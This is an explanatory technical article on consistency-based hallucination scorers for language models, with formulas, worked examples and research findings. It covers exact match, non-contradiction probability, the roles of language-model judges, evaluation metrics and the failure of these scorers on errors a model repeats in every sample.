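# Consistency-based hallucination scorers: non-contradiction probability, BERTScore, BLEURT and the language models that judge for them

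## How comparing repeated answers can flag a hallucination

A consistency-based hallucination scorer estimates how far to trust a language model's answer by asking the model the same question several more times and measuring how well the answers agree. Language models build text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by picking likely continuations, and the result can sound plausible and still be wrong. A hallucination is factually false content in an answer. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, distinguish this from a "faithfulness" hallucination, in which the answer strays from the user's instructions or from a document they supplied. Consistency scorers mostly address the factual kind.

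Newer models still hallucinate. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, built for the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines that rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not have the answer. In October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it was 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared with 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol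 at their maximum effort settings. These percentages are not shares of the whole test. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% applies to the other 42%, which means it gave wrong answers to about 5% of all the questions.

Fact-checking systems check a model's answer against a database or a web search. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, point out that such a system can only assess a claim against what its database contains, and Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *UQLM*, add that web searches cause delay and can import errors from the pages they find. Closed-book detection, which some papers call "zero-resource", uses no documents, search or reference answer. The name comes from closed-book question answering, in which the model's own parameters are the only source of the answer (*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, 2026). A closed-book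 detector may use a second model to compare texts, but it uses no outside evidence about the fact.

A consistency-based scorer can use the randomness in a language model's output. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Manakul and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts. After "Lionel Messi is a", nearly all the probability may fall on "footballer", because the training text mentioned him so often. After "John Smith is a", the probability spreads over many professions. A single continuation of either prompt will look equally assured, but across twenty continuations of each, the Messi answers will mostly agree and the Smith answers will scatter. Saying that a model "knows" a fact means little more here than that it assigns most of the probability to the right answer. The scorer can measure only how concentrated the answers are, so it misses what *Diversity-Oriented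 Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes as a model consistently repeating the same incorrect answer.

If the provider reveals the token probabilities, a scorer can measure the concentration from a single answer, without generating more. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) call scorers of this type white-box in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*. (Kang and colleagues call the same methods "gray-box" and keep "white-box" for methods that inspect a model's internal activations, so the labels vary between papers.) Many commercial interfaces don't provide the probabilities. A black-box scorer needs only the text of the answers, which is why *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, recommends this type for closed models that users can query but cannot inspect. However, it needs extra answers to compare, and sampling five of them takes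 roughly six times as much generation as producing one answer.

### The pipeline

Most black-box scorers follow one procedure, which Bouchard and Chauhan set out formally. The question goes to the model once, and the reply is the original response, $y$, the answer whose reliability is in doubt. The same question then goes to the model $m$ more times at a temperature above zero. Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token; at zero the model would return much the same text every time. The further replies are the sampled responses, $\tilde{y}_1, \dots, \tilde{y}_m$. A comparison function $a$ takes the original response and one sampled response and returns a number, normally between 0 for no agreement and 1 for full agreement. The average of these numbers is the confidence score:

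$$s(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a(y, \tilde{y}_j)$$

The detector flags $y$ as a likely hallucination if $s(y)$ falls below a threshold $\tau$. Each sample meets only the original, never another sample, so the score belongs to one particular answer and not to the question as a whole. (Semantic entropy, a close relative, works the other way: it groups all the answers by meaning, gives none of them special status and measures how scattered the groups are.)

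No value of $\tau$ suits every case. Bouchard and Chauhan advise choosing it based on the scorer, the data and how serious a missed hallucination is compared with a false alarm. A hospital and a trivia app would presumably choose different values. The operator also decides what to do with a flagged answer, and can block it or send it to a human reviewer. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* (Chen and Mueller, 2023) suggests two more options, passing the question to a different model or replying "I don't know".

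### A worked example, and the exact match rate

Suppose the question is when the Eiffel Tower opened, and the original response is "It opened in 1889.", which is correct. Five sampled responses come back:

| Sample | Text | Identical to the original? | How a reader would judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It opened in 1889. | Yes | Agrees |
| 2 | The tower opened to the public in 1889. | No | Agrees |
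| 3 | 1889. | No | Agrees |
| 4 | It opened in 1887. | No | Contradicts |
| 5 | It opened in the late nineteenth century. | No | Compatible, but vaguer |

Sample 4 is a plausible sort of mistake, since construction began in 1887.

The simplest comparison function returns 1 if two strings are identical and 0 if they are not. Averaging it over the samples gives the exact match rate:

$$\mathrm{EMR}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[y = \tilde{y}_j] = \frac{1+0+0+0+0}{5} = 0.2$$

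With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would flag a true answer that three of the five samples repeat. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would prevent this, but the detector would then miss bad answers too. A model that was purely guessing and returned "It opened in" followed by five different years, one of them 1889, would also score 0.2. String matching gives "1889." and "It opened in 1887." the same score of zero, so it cannot distinguish a change of wording from a change of fact.

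Removing capitals and punctuation does not help much, because samples 2 and 3 still differ from the original. Limiting the answer to the year in the prompt should make the first three samples all match, which raises the rate to at least 0.6. Bouchard and Chauhan accordingly recommend exact matching for tasks with a unique, closed-form answer, such as arithmetic or multiple choice. It is close to useless for summaries, because two good versions almost never share every word.

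It is less clear what a better function should return. Counting the samples that state the same year gives 3 of 5, or 0.6. Counting those that do not contradict the original gives 4 of 5, or 0.8, because "the late nineteenth century" in sample 5 is compatible with 1889. But it is equally compatible with 1887, so sample 5 arguably does not support the original at all. Scorers treat such samples differently, and choosing between their approaches is a matter of judgment.

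### From translation metrics to uqlm

Looser ways of comparing two texts existed long before anyone used them to detect hallucinations. Machine translation researchers wanted to score a system's output against a human translation without paying people to read every sentence. BLEU (2002) does this by counting the word sequences the two texts share, and ROUGE (2004) does something similar for summaries. Bouchard and Chauhan note that such metrics are very sensitive to word order and often miss a paraphrase. Two metrics from 2020, BERTScore and BLEURT, use neural networks instead of counting. BERTScore matches each token in one text to the token in the other with the closest contextual embedding, a list of numbers that represents a token's meaning in its sentence. BLEURT uses a model trained to predict human ratings of how well one text conveys the meaning of another.

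All of these metrics assume a trusted reference text. In 2023, Manakul and colleagues at the University of Cambridge introduced SelfCheckGPT, which replaces the reference with the model's own sampled responses. They had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages about people and checked each sentence against further passages from the same prompt. They tried five kinds of comparison, including BERTScore, a prompted language model and a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Their scale is the reverse of a confidence score, with 1 meaning hallucinated.

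Chen and Mueller, at the company Cleanlab and the University of Maryland, published BSDetector in the same year. It scores whole answers to questions, whereas SelfCheckGPT scores sentences, and it combines two signals. The first is agreement between the samples and the original answer, measured with both an NLI model and exact matching. The second is the language model's response when asked directly whether its answer was right.

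By 2025 there were many such methods, with different scales and scattered code. Bouchard and Chauhan, at the American health-care company CVS Health, adapted a selection of them to return a confidence score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a hallucination is less likely. They released these scorers in an open-source Python package, uqlm (for "uncertainty quantification for language models"), which Bouchard and colleagues described in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026. One reason they give for creating another package is that SelfCheckGPT's own code covers a narrow set of techniques and requires users to generate the answers separately, whereas uqlm generates and scores them in one call. CVS Health's *uqlm* documentation now lists five families of scorer: black-box, white-box, language-model judges, weighted combinations of these, and scorers for long texts.

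### Three jobs for a language model

Besides answering the question, language models have three other roles in this field. These roles are easy to confuse because people loosely call all three "LLM-as-a-judge".

An agreement judge decides whether two texts say the same thing, or whether one supports the other. For example, the prompted version of SelfCheckGPT asks the judge to answer yes or no to whether a sampled passage supports a sentence from the original. Given "It opened in 1889." and "It opened in 1887.", an agreement judge should answer no, and it needs no information about the Eiffel Tower to do so.

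A correctness judge receives the question and one answer, with no reference answer, and decides whether the answer is true. Bouchard and Chauhan's prompt allows three replies, "Correct", "Incorrect" and "I am not sure", scored 1, 0 and 0.5. This judge needs to have the relevant facts right, such as a date. If the same model wrote the answer, the gap in its training that caused a mistake may also prevent it from detecting that mistake.

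A grader produces a benchmark's labels by comparing each answer with a reference, here "1889". It isn't used on live users' questions, because those have no reference answers. Its mistakes do harm indirectly, by making a good scorer look bad or a bad one look good. In uqlm, a user who wants to tune a weighted combination of scorers has to supply reference answers. If the user provides no grading function, the model that wrote the original responses also grades them.

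### Measuring a scorer

Once a grader or a human has labelled a set of answers as right or wrong, researchers can check how well the confidence scores separate the two groups. The most common measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0.5 for random guessing. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

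AUC-PR is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the detector's threshold moves. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations, and recall is the share of all hallucinations that the detector flags. Random guessing gives an AUC-PR equal to the share of the data that is hallucinated, rather than a fixed 0.5. In Manakul and colleagues' set, about 73% of the sentences contained errors, so guessing would score about 0.73. An AUC-PR of 0.75 would therefore be poor on their data but impressive on a set with few errors.

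F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one chosen threshold, and it depends heavily on which class counts as the target. Bouchard and Chauhan compute F1 for finding correct answers. With that choice, if a model is right 90% of the time, a detector that never flags anything scores 0.95.

Calibration is a separate property that describes how closely the scores match the actual share of correct answers. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of answers with a score near 0.8 are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bands by score, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its size. Halving every score would not change AUROC, because the order stays the same, but it could make calibration much worse. That would be acceptable for someone who only wants to send the lowest-scoring tenth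 of answers to a reviewer, but it would mislead someone who reads 0.8 as an 80% chance of being right.

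## Sampling the answers, and errors that every sample repeats

A consistency score depends partly on the temperature, prompt and number of samples the operator chooses. These choices determine how much compute the score takes and how finely it separates firm answers from guesses. They help much less in detecting a false answer that the model gives every time.

### Temperature and prompt

At each step a language model gives every possible next token $i$ a raw number $z_i$. The temperature, $T$, controls how the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

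$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the software uses the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature favours the most likely token more strongly, and a higher one makes the probabilities more equal. Suppose a model gives 1889 a probability of 0.6 as the Eiffel Tower's opening year, 1887 a probability of 0.3 and 1890 a probability of 0.1, and assume for simplicity that each year is one token. At $T = 0.5$ the formula squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The chance that a sample repeats "1889" rises from 60% to 78%, although the model is the same. A threshold that works at one temperature may therefore fail at another.

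Researchers usually generate the original response at or near temperature zero and the samples at a higher temperature. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, explain that an answer generated at zero reflects the model's best choice and makes experiments easier to reproduce. They drew their samples at 0.5. Manakul and colleagues used 1.0, as did Chen and Mueller.

Raising the temperature further would produce more variety, but Chen and Mueller warn that it eventually produces nonsense. Their BSDetector also changes the prompt. It first sends the model the original question unaltered, but for the samples it adds a request for a step-by-step explanation before the answer. They also tried adding made-up context and giving the model a persona, and found that the step-by-step request worked best. The table gives the AUROC for GPT-3.5 Turbo of BSDetector's full score, which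 includes the model's assessment of its own answer.

| Question set | 5 samples, ordinary prompt | 5 samples, step-by-step prompt | 10 samples, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.837 | 0.951 | 0.961 |
| SVAMP (school mathematics) | 0.882 | 0.927 | 0.937 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.665 | 0.769 | 0.802 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.792 | 0.817 | 0.814 |

Chen and Mueller credit the improvement to more varied samples, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Reasoning in steps also makes models better at arithmetic, so on GSM8K the samples were likely more accurate than the original responses, only 47% of which were right. If so, BSDetector was comparing each original response with more carefully reasoned ones, which is a different test from whether the model repeats itself. On TriviaQA, where reasoning does little to supply a missing fact, the new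 prompt added only 0.025.

### How many samples to draw

Some simple statistics suggest why extra samples soon stop helping. Suppose each comparison returns 0 or 1, and a share $q$ of all the answers the model might give agree with the original. The standard error of a score based on $m$ samples is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{m}}$$

With $q = 0.5$, the noise is 0.22 for five samples and 0.11 for twenty, so quadrupling the number of samples halves it. Once the noise is small compared with the typical gap between the scores of right and wrong answers, reducing it further barely changes the ranking of answers, and therefore AUROC.

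Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, drew ten samples for each question and recomputed their scores with fewer. When they compared single claims with whole sampled responses, going from one sample to three raised AUROC by roughly 0.05 to 0.07, and samples beyond the fifth typically added less than 0.01. More samples helped little or not at all when a scorer was already close to guessing.

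Manakul and colleagues used 20 samples and also saw diminishing gains. With ChatGPT judging agreement, their passage scores correlated with human ratings at 0.765 with 4 samples and 0.783 with 20. Their scorer based on word counts needed the most samples before its performance levelled off, presumably because it has to estimate how common each word is from the samples alone. Increasing BSDetector's samples from five to ten helped noticeably on CSQA, added 0.01 on the two mathematics sets and made no real difference on TriviaQA. Five is a reasonable default, though the evidence comes from a handful of scorers and a task like CSQA may benefit from a few more.

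SelfCheckGPT draws 20 samples in addition to the original answer, so it needs 21 generations per question. BSDetector makes eight calls, one for the original answer, five for samples and two for follow-up questions, and its samples are longer because they include an explanation. An operator can generate the independent samples in parallel, so the user's wait need not grow as fast as the bill. Comparing the answers takes little compute if a small model does it. Chen and Mueller call the compute used by their NLI model negligible compared with that used to generate the answers.

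### What agreement measures

Suppose a scorer had a perfect comparison function, which returned 1 whenever a sample meant the same as the original response $y$ and 0 otherwise. Let $\pi_T(y)$ be the probability that the model, sampled at temperature $T$, gives an answer with that meaning. The expected score is then

$$\mathbb{E}[s(y)] = \pi_T(y)$$

and drawing more samples brings the actual score closer to this value. Nothing in the equation refers to whether $y$ is true. To use the score as a hallucination detector, one has to add an assumption: across the questions that users ask, true answers tend to have a higher $\pi_T$ than false ones. That can hold for one subject and fail for another, and neither a better comparison function nor a larger $m$ will make it hold.

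The Eiffel Tower example shows what happens when every sample repeats the same error. Suppose the original response and all five samples are "It opened in 1887." The exact match rate is 1. An NLI model should find almost no contradiction between identical sentences, so the non-contradiction probability is close to 1. BERTScore pairs every token with an identical one, so the score is 1 or very nearly 1. BLEURT should be near the top of its scale, and an agreement judge should answer yes all five times. Semantic entropy is zero because all the answers fall into one group.

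| Way of counting agreement | "1889", with the mixed samples of the earlier example | "1887", repeated in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Same year | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| No contradiction | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The false answer beats the true one on every row. Any threshold that flags "1887" also flags "1889".

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested whether existing detectors track consistency or correctness. They gave multiple-choice questions to 16 open models and varied the prompt instead of the temperature. For TruthfulQA, a set built around popular misconceptions, they put six example questions before each test question and shuffled the examples into 50 orders. For the medical set Med-HALT, they shuffled the answer options 20 ways, and for Wiki-FACTOR, drawn from Wikipedia, they had a model write 10 paraphrases. They counted a model's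 answer as consistent if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt led to the same choice at least 80% of the time.

Rearranging the answer options in Med-HALT hardly changed the models' accuracy, but it often changed which answers they chose. Llama2-13B-Chat got about 35% of the questions right in every arrangement, yet its choice changed on about 60% of them. Llama3-8B-Instruct was about as accurate, and its choice changed on 31%.

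Ganesh and colleagues then tested four detectors. Perplexity measures how improbable the chosen option is under the model, and entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the options. Surprisal compares the model's internal representations of the question with and without the answer. "SelfCheck" prompts the model to judge whether the answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes". For each of the 16 models, they averaged a detector's scores over the right answers and over the wrong ones, then used a Wilcoxon test on the 16 pairs of averages to check for a reliable difference. They repeated this to compare consistent with inconsistent answers. A low p-value means the detector separates the two groups.

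| Benchmark and groups compared | Perplexity | Entropy | Surprisal | SelfCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, right or wrong | 0.899 | 0.063 | 0.782 | 0.065 |
| TruthfulQA, consistent or not | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.025 | <0.001 |
| Wiki-FACTOR, right or wrong | 0.039 | <0.001 | 0.231 | 0.001 |
| Wiki-FACTOR, consistent or not | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.003 | 0.058 |
| Med-HALT, right or wrong | <0.001 | 0.404 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
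| Med-HALT, consistent or not | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.008 | <0.001 |

At the 0.05 significance level, the detectors separated consistent from inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 tests and right from wrong ones in 6. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that detectors pick up consistency and not correctness. The results on TruthfulQA support this, but most of the detectors picked up both on the other two sets, and SelfCheck did better with correctness than with consistency on Wiki-FACTOR. A p-value doesn't measure how large a difference is, and averaging discards much of what a detector might reveal about single answers, as they acknowledge. None of the four detectors samples answers. The study supports the general point about uncertainty, but the equation above is a more direct argument about sampling-based scorers.

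### How common repeated errors are

One TruthfulQA question is about who was first in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up a bus seat to a white passenger. The reference answer is Claudette Colvin, who did so nine months before Rosa Parks. Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently chose Parks, and Ganesh and colleagues suspect that it learned the version of the story that is more common online. Sampling cannot expose an error like this, because the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

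Tan and colleagues counted such cases with a strict definition. For each wrong answer given at temperature zero, they drew 15 samples at 0.5 and called the error self-consistent only if all 16 answers meant the same thing according to an NLI model. An error that recurred in 14 of the 15 samples therefore counted as inconsistent, which lowers the count. But the low sampling temperature raises it, because answers are more likely to repeat at 0.5 than at 1.0.

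They applied the definition to nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and school science questions. Larger models made markedly fewer inconsistent errors. Repeated errors stayed about level or rose slightly with model size, so they made up a growing share of the mistakes.

Next they tested detectors on each kind of error separately, using the same correct answers for comparison. Over four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on repeated ones. The second range follows almost entirely from the definition. A repeated error gets the highest possible confidence score, so a correct answer can tie with it but never beat it. AUROC counts a tie as half a win. If 80% of the correct answers also get the top score, the AUROC is 0.4. (It can edge above 0.5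 in practice, presumably because the scorer's own ten samples are a fresh draw and do not always agree.)

Other kinds of detector also did worse on repeated errors, though their performance fell less. AUROC was 0.46 to 0.63 for token probabilities and 0.53 to 0.75 for asking the model whether its answer was true. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.75 to 0.86, which suggests that the activations contain some information about truth that is missing from the answers.

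These figures imply that a scorer's overall AUROC can fall as the model it checks gets better. If a share $w$ of the errors are repeated ones, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = w \cdot \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{repeated}} + (1-w)\cdot \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{inconsistent}}$$

For Llama3.1-8B on the science questions, the AUROC was 0.46 for repeated errors and 0.88 for inconsistent ones. The overall AUROC would be 0.78 if a quarter of the errors were repeated, and 0.57 if three quarters were. A stronger model that avoided most of the inconsistent errors would make fewer mistakes in total, but the scorer would catch a smaller fraction of them. This is a reason to distrust a benchmark result from an older or weaker model than the one in use.

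A model can also be confidently wrong about something it gets right in other circumstances. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) picked questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then put them in two new settings, a message in the voice of a child working on a school project and a story about two students, Alice and Bob, with deliberate spelling mistakes. Some answers became wrong, and between 10% and 40% of these new errors, depending on the model, question set and measure of certainty, were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. These percentages cover only errors on questions that the model could answer, not all hallucinations. Certainty on such errors was as high in the larger Gemma-2-27B as in Gemma-2-9B, or slightly higher.

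Both studies used models from 2024 that are small by current standards. Their results give no sign that scale alone removes repeated errors, but they cannot show how often the leading models of late 2026 make such errors.

### Training that narrows the answers

Developers usually train a chat model in stages. The model first learns to predict text, and instruction tuning then teaches it to follow requests. Preference training often follows, teaching it to produce the kind of answer that raters liked. Sampled answers are likely to vary less after preference training, because raising the probability of favoured answers lowers that of the alternatives.

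Simhi and colleagues found a shift of this kind. In one of their settings, about 20% of the basic Mistral model's errors had a certainty of 0.5 or more. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a certainty of 0.9 or more. Llama and Gemma models showed similar changes. In an example from Ganesh and colleagues, Llama3-8B and its instruction-tuned version both gave wrong answers to a question about a pregnant woman whose symptoms suggested Lyme disease. When the researchers shuffled the options, the basic model switched between answers, which a consistency check would detect. The tuned model kept choosing tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy.

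Tuning does not always have this effect, or not to the same degree, since Llama2-13B-Chat is also tuned and it changed its choice on most of Med-HALT. These comparisons also do not separate the effect of preference training from that of the rest of the tuning. In practice, many scores at exactly 1 are a sign of trouble, because tied scores cannot be used to decide which answers to review first. BSDetector alters the prompt to address this, and raising the temperature is another option, but both only spread out the probability that the model already has. If almost none of it is on the right answer, five samples are unlikely to include that answer.

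### When correct answers vary

A consistency scorer can also fail in the opposite way, by giving a true answer a low score. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, describe a case in which ChatGPT, at temperature zero, correctly answered whether any US senator had ever represented a certain state and attended a certain college. At a higher temperature, it gave several wrong answers to the same question. A consistency scorer would have flagged the correct answer because the wrong samples contradicted it.

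Sampled answers can differ and still all be right. Asked when the Eiffel Tower opened, a model might reply "31 March 1889", the date of the inauguration, or "May 1889", when the public could first go up. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of asking for the profession of Katherine Ryan, who is a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer. If a model names one of the five at random, the chance that a sample matches the original is 0.2, the same as for a model guessing among five years. A scorer that penalises only contradictions may accept "comedian" and "actress" as consistent, but one that requires the same meaning will not.

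Chen and Mueller think answers to a vague question should vary, because a well-trained model should consider several answers when the question allows them. A low score is then a useful warning against treating one answer as the only one, but it does not show that the answer is false. The score alone also cannot show whether the question was vague or the model lacked the knowledge to answer it. Ganesh and colleagues examined the TruthfulQA questions on which Llama3-8B-Instruct gave inconsistent answers and found that most needed clarification or had an unusual reference answer, such as "I have no comment".

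Rewriting an ambiguous question can help. "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" has one complete answer, and samples that list all five professions will agree. But someone has to notice the ambiguity first. Evaluations mostly avoid the problem by using questions with short, unique answers, so their results probably understate how many false alarms ordinary users would see.

### Rephrasing the question

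If an error depends on the wording of a question, other wordings may expose it. Zhang and colleagues use this idea in SAC3 (semantic-aware cross-check consistency). A language model writes several questions equivalent to the original, and a further prompt filters out any whose meaning has changed. The target model answers the remaining questions, and an agreement judge compares each question-answer pair with the original pair. The comparison must include the questions because "no" to one wording can mean the same as "yes" to another.

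One example is the question "Is 3691 a prime number?" The model repeatedly answered no, though its reasons varied. It gave 7 and 13 as divisors, and in one sample 7 and 19. But 3691 is prime, and the same model answered yes when asked "Is the number 3691 prime?" or whether the number's only factors were itself and one. The original answer was therefore consistent with its own samples but contradicted the answers to every rephrasing.

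SAC3 also puts the original and rephrased questions to a second model and adds up the disagreements. On two sets of yes-or-no questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.994 and 0.970. On two sets of open questions, it reached 0.880 and 0.772, which was 0.138 and 0.067 higher than comparing samples from the original model alone. The figures for open questions are the better guide because, in one of the yes-or-no sets, every number was prime, so the right answer was always yes, and the researchers had written the false answers themselves instead of collecting the model's own mistakes.

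Rephrasing should work best on fragile errors, like those that Simhi and colleagues produced by changing the setting of a question. It is less promising for errors like the Rosa Parks one, because the model has presumably learned the popular story in many wordings. A rephrasing that subtly changes the question also creates disagreement between answers that would otherwise agree, and the only safeguard is to have another language model judge whether the two questions are equivalent.

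### Comparing with a second model

A second model may not share the first one's mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. This must be partly because the Llama model is five times larger and contains more knowledge, so two models of similar ability might share errors more often.

In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) asked how much a second model could add. They first estimated the best result possible without one. For each question, they used an NLI model to score how strongly each sample entailed each of the others, and they trained a small neural network to predict hallucinations from these tables of scores. Because the network had seen labelled examples and could learn almost any rule, they took its AUROC as an approximate ceiling. The best existing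 method came close to this ceiling in every setting, although which method was best varied.

This ceiling applies to methods that use only the information in those tables. A better judge of whether two answers agree would produce better tables and might still bring gains, but the result suggests that cleverer ways of combining the same comparisons would add little. The ceiling rose when the researchers added a table comparing the first model's samples with a second model's, even where the second model was weaker. A simple weighted average of the two kinds of disagreement came close to the new ceiling.

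In the Eiffel Tower case, suppose the first model always answers 1887 and the second always answers 1889. Agreement within the first model is 1, agreement between the models is 0, and with equal weights the score falls from 1 to 0.5. The score would also be 0.5 if the first model were right and the second wrong. When the models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the score doesn't identify which, so a weak second model catches some errors but also raises false alarms.

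Sampling from a second model roughly doubles the computation. To reduce this, Xue and colleagues propose a procedure that accepts an answer if the first model's samples agree closely, rejects it if they disagree widely, and calls the second model only for cases in between. They report that detection performance stays high across 20 pairs of models with much less computation. But if a false answer appears in every sample, the samples show no disagreement, so the procedure accepts it without calling the second model.

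*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* reports that, where each model's own samples agreed, disagreement between models was higher on wrong answers than on correct ones. An operator who worries mainly about repeated errors should therefore send the most consistent answers to the second model. With a good model, these may be most of the answers, so checking only those would save little.

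Tan and colleagues propose a check that takes less computation and needs no samples from the second model. The second model processes the question and the first model's answer once, and a classifier trained on labelled examples uses the second model's internal activations to predict whether the answer is wrong. For repeated errors by Qwen2.5-7B on the science questions, a classifier on that model's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825. A classifier on the activations of Llama3.1-70B reached 0.874, and combining the two raised this only to 0.879. The check therefore works nearly as well without access to the first model's internals, so it can be used on closed models if the operator has labelled answers for training and can run an open model as the checker. Larger checkers from a different model family did best.

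A second model doesn't help with an error that both models have learned. The 9.6% overlap comes from only one pair of models, and it could well be higher for popular misconceptions, since models from different companies train on much of the same web text.

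## Non-contradiction probability

Non-contradiction probability (NCP) compares answers with a natural language inference (NLI) model and lowers the confidence score only when the model finds a contradiction. It is one part of Chen and Mueller's BSDetector and a separate scorer in uqlm. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) applies it to short answers but not to long texts or code.

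### What an NLI model does

An NLI model is a classifier that takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates how they are related. Entailment means that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is true. Contradiction means that they cannot both be true, and neutral covers everything else. The model computes a raw number for each label, $z_e$, $z_n$ and $z_c$, and converts these into probabilities that add up to one. For contradiction:

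$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e}+e^{z_n}+e^{z_c}}$$

The order of the texts matters. "The tower opened on 31 March 1889" entails "The tower opened in 1889", but the reverse is neutral, because the tower could have opened on another day that year.

Most NLI models in this field were trained on MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), a 2018 collection of English sentence pairs. People read a sentence and wrote three more: one that had to be true given the first, one that might be true and one that had to be false. Uncertainty scorers usually use microsoft/deberta-large-mnli, a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa model fine-tuned on these pairs. Bouchard and Chauhan use it for NCP, and *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* still used it for a related scorer in November 2026.

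### From contradictions to a score

Let $\eta(a, b)$ be the contradiction probability when $a$ is the premise and $b$ the hypothesis. For the original response $y$ and a sampled response $\tilde{y}_j$, the scorer runs the NLI model in both directions and takes the mean:

$$p_j = \frac{\eta(y, \tilde{y}_j) + \eta(\tilde{y}_j, y)}{2}$$

In logic, contradiction has no direction: if one statement rules out another, the second also rules out the first. A classifier can still return two different numbers, and Chen and Mueller average them to reduce this effect of position. The scorer then averages over the $m$ samples and subtracts the result from one:

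$$\mathrm{NCP}(y) = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j$$

Five samples therefore require ten runs of the NLI model. The table applies the formula to the Eiffel Tower answers, where the original response is "It opened in 1889." The probabilities are invented for illustration, and each is an average over both directions.

| Sampled response | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1889. | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
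| The tower opened to the public in 1889. | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 1889. | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| It opened in 1887. | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| It opened in the late nineteenth century. | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.224 | 0.094 | 0.682 |

The average contradiction probability is 0.224, so NCP is 0.776. At a threshold of 0.5, exact matching flags this true answer, but NCP does not.

### What to do with "neutral"

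The three probabilities add up to one, so NCP is the average entailment probability plus the average neutral probability, here 0.682 + 0.094. NCP therefore counts neutral as agreement. Some scorers use only the entailment probability, which gives 0.682 for this example.

Most of the difference comes from the vague fifth sample. "It opened in 1889" entails "It opened in the late nineteenth century", so the entailment probability in that direction might be 0.96. The reverse probability might be 0.04, because the second sentence doesn't specify the year. The average is 0.50, while NCP gives the same sample 0.90, almost as much as an exact repetition.

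Because of this leniency, NCP can miss a guess. Suppose the original response is "It opened in 1887" and every sample is "It opened in the nineteenth century." NCP should be high because no sample contradicts the original, but no sample supports 1887 either. *Revisiting NLI* (2025), which compares answers with references, uses entailment because a lack of contradiction does not show that two texts have the same meaning.

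The problem is probably worse for free-form answers, where outright contradictions are rare. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) used an NLI model trained on MNLI to compare models' answers with the consensus of human answers. The NLI model labelled fewer than 7% of any model's answers as contradictions. The paper attributes this to answers that address the same subject as the reference but neither follow from it nor conflict with it. If sampled answers relate to one another in the same way, NCP will be close to 1 for most questions, which leaves little range for separating good answers from bad ones.

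SelfCheckGPT's NLI version leaves out the neutral label altogether. Manakul and colleagues compute

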